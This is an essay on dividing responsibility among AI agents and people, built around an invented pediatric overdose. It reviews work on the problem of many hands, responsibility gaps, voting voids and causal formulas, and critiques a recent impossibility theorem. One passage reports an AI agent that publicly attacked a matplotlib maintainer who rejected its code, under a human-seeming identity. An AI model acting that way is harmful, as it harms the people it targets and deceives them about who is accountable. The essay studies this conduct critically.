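# Assigning responsibility when AI agents and people produce an outcome together

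## What it means to hold someone responsible for a joint outcome

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as databases and search engines. Organisations now give agents work that people used to do, and one task may pass through several agents and several people. If the result harms someone, it is often unclear who caused the harm, who deserves criticism and who should pay. Philosophers and lawyers studied how these questions arise in large organisations long before AI agents existed, and computer scientists have since joined them.

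### An invented overdose

A clinician asks a hospital's AI system to prepare a drug order for a child who weighs 44 pounds, about 20 kilograms. A planning agent, which breaks the request into steps, copies the weight from the child's record but passes on the number 44 without its unit. A dosing agent from another company could flag the missing unit, but instead it reads the number as kilograms and calculates more than twice the right dose. The order goes to a pharmacist for approval. After years of needless flags, this pharmacist no longer acts on them. The pharmacist approves the order, and the child receives an overdose.

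Under the case's fixed rule, the overdose is prevented only if the planning agent keeps the unit, or if the dosing agent flags the error and the pharmacist acts on the flag. Without a flag, even an attentive pharmacist can't prevent it.

Something similar has happened without AI agents. In 2013 a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic pills when the right dose was one. He had a seizure and recovered. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* traces the error to the default unit of measurement in the ordering system. A robot then packed the pills. The hospital had dropped the step in which a pharmacist checked the robot, according to a hospital pharmacist whose account appears on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there who wrote a book around the error,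 argued in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that if it could happen at that hospital, it could happen anywhere. The pharmacist's habit in the example is also realistic. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms make overriding alerts a reflex, and says override rates can exceed 90 per cent.

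### How a delegation chain fits together

A delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs by which a task passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents, tools or people. It starts with a principal, the person or organisation the agents act for. An orchestrating agent receives the request, splits it up and gives the pieces to subagents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report, where one subagent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and the orchestrator combines the results. Subagents call tools, which do one fixed job and return a result. Before a step with serious consequences, the chain may stop until a person approves it. In the overdose case, the hospital is the principal, the planning agent is the orchestrator, the dosing agent is a subagent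 that accesses the patient record through a tool, and the pharmacist is the approver. Two further roles are outside the chain, the developer, who builds an AI system, and the deployer, who puts it to use. The case has two developers, and the hospital is the only deployer.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about the overdose can easily misunderstand one another, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in the 1960s. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI systems and sets conditions for each meaning.

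Causal responsibility is how much a party's act or omission made a difference to the outcome. The usual test is counterfactual and considers what would have happened if one thing had been different. If the planning agent had kept the unit, the child would have received the right dose. If only the dosing agent had behaved differently, the pharmacist would have ignored its flag, and if only the pharmacist had, there would have been no flag to act on. By this test only the planning agent caused the overdose, which seems too lenient on everyone else. Porter and colleagues prefer a wider test, on which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The lost unit and the missing flag suffice together but not alone, so both are causes. The pharmacist's habit also counts as a cause, because it and the lost unit suffice together. That conclusion is open to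 doubt, since the pharmacist never had a flag to ignore. Neither test gives each party a numerical share of responsibility, which requires a formula.

A party is blameworthy if it deserves moral criticism, given what it knew and could have done. Porter and colleagues argue that a blameworthy party must have caused the outcome, had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. They hold that AI systems cannot be blameworthy, because a system cannot choose not to act as it does. On their view, the planning agent is therefore not blameworthy, even though it is the clearest cause of the outcome.

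The case against the pharmacist is weaker than it looks. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 82 and 96.8 per cent of dose alerts, and that expert raters judged between 43.9 and 88.8 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Ignoring a flag is therefore normal and often correct, although a pharmacist who routinely ignores all flags will also miss the ones that matter. Working conditions also affect how much blame the pharmacist deserves. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) describe a personnel officer who relies on software to rate job applicants because she is poorly trained, she has little time and management pushes her to use it. They conclude that she is not the only person morally responsible for the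 results. A hospital manager who knew that pharmacists overrode nearly every flag, and still counted their approval as a safeguard, may deserve more criticism than the pharmacist.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) draw on public administration research to divide this process into three phases: one party gives an account, the two parties debate it, and the other party passes judgment. In the overdose case, the hospital is the natural party to give the account because it chose both agents, and because the family knows the hospital but has probably never heard of either software company. The hospital owes the family an explanation even if an inquiry finds that none of its staff behaved badly.

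Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty, and it can fall on a party that deserves no blame. Porter and colleagues point out that an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and that the law can hold a producer strictly liable for a defective product. The hospital or the planning agent's developer might therefore have to pay. They also warn that the nearest clinician may be held liable, since that clinician is often the easiest person to sue. In the moral version of this, a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone.

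There is also a duty to prevent a repeat, which need not fall on whoever is to blame. The dosing agent's developer is well placed to meet it. If the agent refused every weight without a unit, it would protect patients at every hospital that uses it, even when the pharmacist is inattentive. However, a flag from the agent would not, by itself, have saved this child.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the general difficulty the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected two common solutions, holding the person at the top responsible and holding the group responsible as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains why. A leader who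 "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and the gesture tends to end the search for anyone else responsible. If only the organisation is responsible, all its members are equally blameworthy or all have an excuse, whatever each did.

Thompson instead asks of each individual whether an act or omission was a cause, and whether compulsion or ignorance excuses it. This test identifies responsible people more often than one might expect, provided the outcome is described narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm of a huge oil spill, but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions at the well. In the hospital, no one person produced the overdose, but an engineer may have designed a message format with no field for a unit of weight. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than people hope. Thompson argues that competent officials should expect common kinds of fault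 even when they cannot foresee the particular mistake, and lost units and ignored alarms are both common.

Thompson concedes that after everyone has taken their proper share of blame, the damage can still exceed anything the individuals did. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap here, because someone seems to be owed an answer for the harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Thompson proposes that investigators separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation should then name overseers to watch that structure, correct it, and answer for it if it fails again. Thompson faults the commission on the September 11 attacks for neglecting the individual errors. It declined to single out officials and wrote instead that "information was not shared", so a reformer cannot tell whose job to change. At the hospital, Thompson's remedy would mean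 naming a person who must track how often pharmacists override flags and do something about it.

### What AI agents add

Thompson's officials held known posts, worked at human speed and could lose their jobs. Investigators cannot count on any of this with AI agents.

An organisation chart exists before anything goes wrong, whereas an agent may pick a subagent or a tool in the middle of a task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A passes a task to agent B, and B uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows B's request, but not that A began the task or that the add-on was chosen on the spot. An investigator can therefore identify the executor from the log, but not the rest of the chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that the orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of a subagent's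 reasoning, while the subagent controls the action without knowing the wider context. In the dosing case, for example, the agent that controlled the dose never saw the word "pounds".

Agents from different companies make this worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, observe that an organisation which runs every agent can inspect and change them all, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents join in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose passing liability back along the chain of contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C fails, then A claims against B and B claims against C. As long as each handoff is covered by a contract, this would establish which company pays which, but it would not settle what any of them owes the child.

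Speed undermines the human approval step in particular. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a group of agents before a person can intervene, and that review procedures built for human pace become overloaded. Adding more approvals may not fix this. The pharmacist in the overdose case stopped acting on flags because there were too many.

Some faults arise only when agents work together. A planning agent can safely send weights without units if the receiving agent always asks for the unit, and a dosing agent can safely assume kilograms if the sender always converts to kilograms first. Each could pass its own company's tests, and the error would appear only when a hospital connected them. Such mismatches can pass down long chains of agents because, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero note, current agents tend to carry out any request that does not trip a safety filter. *Agents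 of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents also trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread across owners, users and system designers in ways that make it hard to assign clearly.

Finally, agents cannot be punished in any ordinary sense, and they have no money of their own to pay with. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are short-lived and that the threat of dismissal or liability does not apply to them. Some proposals would narrow this difference between agents and people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero would require an agent to lodge a deposit before it starts work and forfeit it if it fails. Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability directly. In their hypothetical earthquake rescue, a human operator questions a delivery robot about a late delivery, learns that it followed a rule about when to request new maps, and changes the rule for all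 the robots. Both ideas could improve behaviour. But the deposit is a person's or company's money, and changing a rule corrects the robots without punishing them, so people and organisations still take the blame and pay for the damage.

The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom deliberately connected agents to one another, except in software engineering. When a customer-service system did route a query from one agent to another, it usually passed on the whole original context, so little information could get lost. The overdose case assumes a looser arrangement that spans two companies, in a setting where mistakes injure people.

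### What an assessment has to answer

An account of who did what in the overdose has to cover omissions, such as the missing flag, and every handoff, including any that the agents chose for themselves.

A record of events is not enough to establish what made the difference, because that requires a comparison with something that did not happen, such as the same order with the unit kept.

Deciding who is responsible involves asking which people could have known about the problem and acted on it. This includes examining what the pharmacist's screen showed, what managers knew about ignored flags, and whether either developer had tried its agent with a missing unit. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but never sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability, so a finding about the lost unit does not by itself establish that anyone is responsible or liable.

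Who should answer for the outcome, to whom, and with what consequences? The child's family, a court and a regulator could each have good reason to seek answers from a different party.

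## Arguments and proofs about whether responsibility can go missing

Investigators might learn every step that led to a harm and still find nobody they could fairly hold responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such responsibility gaps occur, and whether they matter if they do. The answer affects what better evidence could achieve, because even a complete record can't identify a responsible party if there isn't one. Since about 2010, some researchers have also tried to settle the question by proof.

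### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument that most later writers answer. It has five steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator can predict it and answers for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers instead.
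3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do once it has adapted.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, has better information than its operator, or works where no expert is available.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

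In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its designer has to permit some errors. Matthias thinks that society will not give up these machines, and that morality and law must therefore find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

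The weak point in Matthias's argument is the inference that nobody had control because nobody could predict the particular error. A manufacturer who knows that its lifts occasionally strand people can limit how long any passenger waits, without knowing who will be stranded or when. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote, because a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But responsibility rarely requires a guarantee. Thompson expected officials to allow for common kinds of fault, and the same standard is appropriate for manufacturers. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

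### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one kind of gap, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. For example, after a crash involving an automated car, the driver, carmaker, software supplier and regulator might each have a legitimate excuse. They also argue that systems that don't learn can create responsibility gaps.

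The other three gaps concern different duties. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on diagnostic software and cannot explain its output to the patient. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain failures in the software that allocated welfare benefits. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, soldiers may know the law of war and still misuse a new weapon because of poor training and pressure from superiors.

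These gaps need different remedies. Software that explained its outputs would help the doctor, but it would not make a secretive contractor publish anything. A culpability gap doesn't have to leave a family without an answer, because the hospital in the overdose case could still explain how its pharmacists came to ignore flags.

### Tracing responsibility back to people

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm caused by an autonomous machine may be blameless. If it isn't, the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

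The argument that responsibility does not go missing is strongest when it starts from people's decision to use the machine. They usually know that it will sometimes fail in ways they cannot list. If they took proper care and the remaining risk was acceptable, a later harm is an accident. Otherwise, they deserve blame for exposing others to the risk. Matthias's premise about control can be true of the machine's particular act while the people who deployed it remain fully responsible for deploying it.

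Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes an established standard of reasonable care. Bridges have such a standard, but lawyers are still arguing over what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together.

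This objection shows that it can be hard to tell a blameless accident from a blameworthy one, but not that some harms are neither. Regulators could make the distinction easier by setting standards. Proportion, the difficulty that Thompson conceded, is a bigger problem for tracing. Investigators might trace a harm to an engineer who left out a field for units, a manager who tolerated ignored flags and a buyer who skipped a joint test, and the three people's combined blame could still seem too small for the harm.

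### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about gaps. As the philosopher Marc Champagne reads him, Königs accepts that autonomous robots produce gaps but denies that these have to be a problem. One of Matthias's own examples supports that position. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, and few people would see a moral crisis in that. If insurance compensated the victims of AI accidents and engineers corrected the systems, it is not obvious what else would be missing.

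Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons for concern. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and angry people with no legitimate target may blame a scapegoat. Insurance and safety regulation could in principle deal with the first two. The third is harder to fix with money, because a family may want someone to admit a wrong, and a payment from a fund does not do that.

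Champagne argues in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that anyone who properly understands the two words cannot accept that a responsibility gap exists and remain indifferent to it. This seems right as a point about language, but it settles little, because someone who shares Königs's optimism can reply that the Mars accident involves no gap in Champagne's sense, since nobody is owed anything. The dispute then returns to whether victims are owed more than compensation and repair. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues more radically that the existing concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

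*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises two further replies based on a kind of responsibility that does not depend on past control. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, who denies that there is an AI responsibility gap, proposes a forward-looking corrective responsibility. In the overdose case, this is the duty to prevent a repeat, which the hospital and both developers can bear even if none of them could have foreseen the harm. Almost every harm would then have a responsible party, but the family would still not know whether anyone did wrong.

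Goetze proposes "moral entanglement", a form of vicarious responsibility, which means answering for something one did not do. Parents apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they supervised the child properly. Developers might be responsible in a similar way for the agents they build. This avoids Matthias's first premise, since the parents' duty did not depend on foreseeing the broken window. But when two developers and a hospital are all entangled in one overdose, it is unclear who should come forward, or how much each should answer for. Kiener (2022) asks whether certain people could close a responsibility gap at will. If they could, they could presumably also decline to, and Thompson's warning about leaders who "take responsibility" would apply to those who accepted.

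### Holding the group responsible

A group might deserve blame that no member deserves alone. The philosopher Christian List, interviewed by Franklin and Rachman in *Q&A* (2026), points out that the law already treats companies this way. A company can be liable when none of its employees, managers or directors is, and in some jurisdictions it can also be guilty of a crime.

List does not think that every collection of individuals is an agent. An agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd moving through a public space is not an agent because, although each person in it watches the pavement and has a destination, the crowd as a whole has no goal and no representation of its surroundings. The crowd may form patterns that nobody intended, but those patterns are not goals.

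A swarm of AI agents may or may not meet the three conditions. A system seems to meet them all for the length of a task if an orchestrating agent keeps a shared plan and a shared record of findings, gives work to subagents, and changes the plan when one of them fails. A thousand agents that visit one website for a thousand unconnected users are more like the crowd, even if together they bring the site down.

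A group can outperform its members without being an agent, so a swarm's impressive results do not show whether it is a group agent. Franklin asked List whether the incidents of 2026, a year in which AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, were early signs of group agency. List began his answer with a different phenomenon, the gain in accuracy from pooling judgments. In the 1990s his colleague Nicholas Miller combined a class's exam answers into one imaginary student who always gave the most common answer, and this student did much better than the average real student. The imaginary student has no goals and does nothing, so it is not an agent.

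Mixed groups of people and AI agents raise a further problem, because being an agent is not enough to deserve blame. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, observes that a dog has goals and acts on them, but nobody thinks it is guilty of dirtying a carpet, because it cannot understand moral matters. A company can understand moral matters through its human members. Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, and that this requires people to play an appropriate role in producing the action. The paper leaves open which roles are appropriate.

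The overdose chain does poorly on both tests. It has a goal, the drug order, and it can act. But the patient's weight lost its unit along the way, and nothing in the chain checked the dose against the patient. The pharmacist was best placed to supply moral judgment but saw neither the missing unit nor a flag. The hospital is a much better candidate. It keeps records, aims to treat patients, can change its procedures, and has managers who could have considered whether pharmacists' approval was still a real safeguard.

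Storrs-Fox argues that the human members of a mixed group may not form a group agent of their own that could be blamed separately from the mixed group. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, share no goals as left-handers and act together only as part of the whole workforce. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handers would not become a group agent as a result.

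Group responsibility addresses the problem of proportion. Storrs-Fox gives the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Each individual's share of the blame might be very small, while the British state was fully culpable. Group responsibility works less well for a swarm of AI agents. List notes that a court can strip a company of its assets and asks what the equivalent would be for AI. In the overdose case, the hospital and the two software companies can already pay. Treating their agents as a separate responsible party would add a defendant with no money and give the companies someone else to blame.

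### Accountability that is absent and accountability that is impossible

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can be held to account. They call this constitutive unaccountability, because the arrangement itself rules accountability out. Most research, they say, instead treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 conditions that can produce constitutive unaccountability and turned each into a question an auditor could ask.

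The framework's most useful part is a scale with three regions. In the first, accountability is absent but existing measures could supply it. For example, a company in which nobody is in charge of harm from its AI can appoint someone. In the middle region, the rules themselves would have to change. Heavier penalties could make neglecting accountability unprofitable, for example, but the firms that benefit from the present rules oppose them. Accountability is impossible only in the third region, where whoever or whatever is supposed to be accountable lacks the necessary capacities, as when people demand remorse from an AI system. Governments can then only shift the burden to people by making them liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

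Accountability is therefore impossible in fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. An AI agent cannot feel remorse, but a person or company may still be able to answer for it. Nguyen and colleagues also say that no effort can achieve accountability while a constitutive arrangement persists. This is close to true by definition, since appointing a responsible person would change the arrangement.

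Nguyen and colleagues tried their questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. One OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. That number is hard to interpret without a second system for comparison, and they acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous one. Some of the questions, such as whether the system can experience consequences, would get the same answer for almost any AI agent. The hidden operator is an example of absent accountability, which a registration rule might have supplied. Another example is that people who build AI systems are often unaware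 of the standards that apply to them, a condition that came up in the interviews but in none of the 15 papers.

### A vote for which nobody is responsible

Formal work on the subject begins by defining "responsible". In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees set three conditions for a person to be responsible for an outcome. The person must be able to plan and tell right from wrong, their act must be a cause of the outcome by the same wide test that Porter and colleagues use, and they must have had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A responsibility void is an outcome of several people's actions for which none of those people meets all three conditions.

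*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a committee that must decide whether to interview a job candidate. Its three members vote on three criteria, and the committee invites her only if a majority finds that she meets every one.

| Question | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is she a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is she a good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
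| Will she do administrative duties? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does she meet all three criteria? | No | No | No | Yes |

Every member thinks the candidate falls short, but the committee invites her anyway. If the invitation turns out to be a mistake, the philosopher Philip Pettit would say that no member is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees disagree. If A had voted "no" on teaching, only C would have voted "yes", and the committee would have turned the candidate down. B and C could each have blocked her in the same way. On their view, there is no responsibility void as long as members may vote against their honest opinion.

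A different rule creates a void that this reply does not remove. Suppose the committee invites the candidate when an odd number of criteria (one or three) get a majority. This rule would make no sense for hiring, but a hall light with several switches works similarly, since every flip reverses the result. Suppose also that each member wants to prevent the invitation and has no idea how the others will vote, and so treats each of their votes as a coin toss. A member's "yes" then gives a criterion a 3/4 chance of a majority, and a "no" gives it a 1/4 chance. A ballot with two "yes" votes or none leads to an invitation with probability 7/16, and a ballot with one or three does so with probability 9/16. With the ballots in the table, all three criteria get a majority, and because three is odd, the committee invites the candidate. But each of those ballots has two "yes" votes, so no member had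 a better option, and by Braham and van Hees's conditions no member is responsible.

Voids are therefore possible, but Duijf and Van De Putte prove that they cannot arise in this kind of voting if the decision rule is monotonic, which roughly means that meeting more criteria never counts against a candidate. Most committees use monotonic rules.

Outside committees, responsibility voids can come from a lack of communication. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made a meeting more likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for missing the other. Engineers at two companies who each had to guess whether the other used pounds or kilograms would be in the same position. But real engineers can telephone each other or attach a unit to the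 number. If the model includes those options, someone could have done better, so there is no void. Whether a void exists therefore depends partly on which choices the analyst includes in the model.

Braham and van Hees also prove that if no single person can force every outcome, a procedure can be free of voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that people are responsible for different features of one result. In their example, three candidates tie for a job in an economics department and the chair's vote decides for Ben. The member who voted for Alice, who works in Ben's field, is responsible for the department hiring in that field but not for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician, is responsible for its hiring a man but not for its hiring in Ben's field. Fragmentation may not be much of a drawback, since Thompson's advice to describe outcomes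 narrowly and ask who is responsible for each part amounts to accepting it.

The limits are stricter for anyone who insists on one fully responsible individual. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when information is perfect, a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the participants choose one of their number to decide alone. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that this is also the only way for more than two agents to avoid sharing responsibility, and that with two agents, one of them must decide alone. The hospital's approval step does not make the pharmacist such a decider, because the pharmacist could not see what had happened to the weight. Shared responsibility is not the same as missing responsibility, and an organisation may reasonably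 prefer it to giving one person all the power.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga make the most ambitious claim of this kind, that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy no fair division of responsibility exists. They give every party, human or AI, a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only a party whose action affected the outcome can have a share.
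- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some minimum level.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly one.

The theorem applies only where a feedback loop includes both people and AI. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Let n be the number of parties in the smallest such loop. An AI agent's autonomy is defined here as the product of two fractions, which measure how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let a be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in these loops. The theorem is that no set of shares satisfies all four axioms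 if a is greater than 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two parties, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The theorem does not cover the overdose chain, which runs in one direction and so has no loop.

The proof takes an outcome that only the parties in the loop can affect. By attributability, nobody else can have a share. A lemma then says that no party in the loop can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because part of what the AI agents do is hidden from everyone else. The foreseeability bound turns this into a cap on each share, so the total is at most

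n × (1 − a).

Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to one. With four parties and an autonomy of 0.8, each share is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.8, so at least a fifth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone. The proof consists of the lemma and this arithmetic, since n shares cannot add up to one if each is capped below 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the proof does not use non-vacuity.

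The lemma fails as stated. Suppose there are only two types of outcome, harm and no harm, and both depend only on the loop. Whatever a party knows, the probabilities it assigns to them must add up to one, so at least one must be 0.5 or more. Under the lemma, neither can exceed 0.2 when autonomy is 0.8. The mistake seems to come from omitting the outcome's baseline probability, which has a term in the appendix but not in the main text's lemma. A physician who knows nothing about an AI agent's reasoning can still predict a result that occurs nine times in ten.

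A repaired lemma would still depend on the foreseeability bound, which is the argument's main philosophical assumption. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The chance of a death is one in six, and if the stranger dies, the shooter is wholly responsible. The axiom allows the shooter a share of at most one sixth. Since nobody else was involved, the other five sixths belong to no one, even though the example contains neither AI nor a feedback loop. Foresight plausibly affects whether a person is blameworthy at all, but it does not follow that a person's share of responsibility can never exceed the foreseeable probability of the outcome.

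The result depends just as much on completeness, the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring only that they add up to some fraction g, which moves the threshold to 1 − g/n, where n is the number of parties. With four parties and g set at 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the example above is no longer impossible. With no minimum total, the threshold is 1, which autonomy can never exceed, so the caps and the total no longer conflict. They defend full allocation partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants. That rule seems to count against their model, since it does not limit any defendant to a capped share.

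The result also changes if a group can hold a share. In the example, the hospital could take the remaining 0.2. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if a causal contribution by the collective is enough, and they suggest dividing responsibility among coalitions, perhaps with the Shapley value, which averages each party's contribution. They add that an impossibility returns at a higher threshold if the group's share is limited by what the group could foresee. The theorem therefore excludes List's proposal by assumption. It also excludes tracing, because the model assumes that parties outside the loop have no effect on the outcome, even the developer who built the system or the hospital manager who decided to install it. The model does allow AI agents to hold shares, which leaves less responsibility unassigned. If only people can be responsible, as Porter and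 colleagues hold for blame, a loop of four with one physician could assign at most 0.2.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes, without deriving it, that the parties' powers of prediction add up to at least one. High caps do not guarantee this, since four parties with caps of 0.5 might each be able to predict the outcome with a probability of only 0.1. The paper therefore does not establish a sharp boundary between systems that people can govern and systems that they cannot. Its related claim that audits and transparency cannot help holds only because it keeps autonomy fixed. Tibebu and Shemtaga agree that transparency lowers an agent's autonomy as they measure it and can bring a system back under the threshold.

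Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran a computer experiment on 3,000 synthetic systems, each with five people and five AI agents, random autonomy levels and random connections. In every system with a loop, the program found unassigned responsibility above the threshold and none below it. The formula guaranteed this result, because the program calculated the unassigned part as 1 − n(1 − a), which is positive exactly when a is greater than 1 − 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiment checks internal consistency and does not validate the model for real systems. They also invented the autonomy figures in their worked examples, and even so, the hospital and the trading firm they describe both fall below the threshold. Testing the model against real systems would require measuring autonomy in working deployments, which they name as the most productive next step.

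## Formulas that divide an outcome among several parties

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem addresses whether shares of responsibility can add up to the whole, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate them. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for that, most of which measure causal responsibility even when they are described as measuring "blame". On the simplest description of the overdose, these formulas give the pharmacist values from zero to one half.

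### Where the but-for test fails

The usual counterfactual test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, fails in a case from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014). An arsonist drops a lit match in a forest and lightning also strikes, and either would have been enough to start the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so under the test neither is a cause of the fire.

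Part of the overdose case has the same structure. Let P stand for the dropped unit, D for the dosing agent's missing flag, and H for the pharmacist's habit of ignoring flags. The case's fixed rule is then

harm = P ∧ (D ∨ H),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". All three were true. D and H are like the match and the lightning, since either is enough once the unit is lost. That is why only the planning agent's error passes the but-for test.

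### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a wider definition that uses a structural causal model. The model is a list of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. In the forest example, F is 1 if there is a fire and 0 if not, and L and M are defined the same way for lightning and a dropped match. Either one is enough to start the fire, so F = max(L, M). If the wood were so wet that a fire needed both, the equation would be F = min(L, M).

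Each equation works in only one direction. An analyst can set M to 0 and work out what happens to the fire, but setting F to 0 does nothing to the lightning. Setting a variable by hand like this is called an intervention. The factors the analyst takes as given, such as oxygen in the air, are called the context.

Informally, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would have depended on it after some change to the other facts. The definition limits which changes count, to exclude causes that never had a chance to operate.

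In symbols, let M now be the whole model, u the context, X = x the possible cause and φ the outcome. The expression [X ← x′] φ means that φ holds after an intervention sets X to x′, and "(M, u) ⊨" means "it is true in this model and context that". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the cause and the outcome happened.
- **AC2.** The variables outside the context split into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ and w such that
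  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually had.
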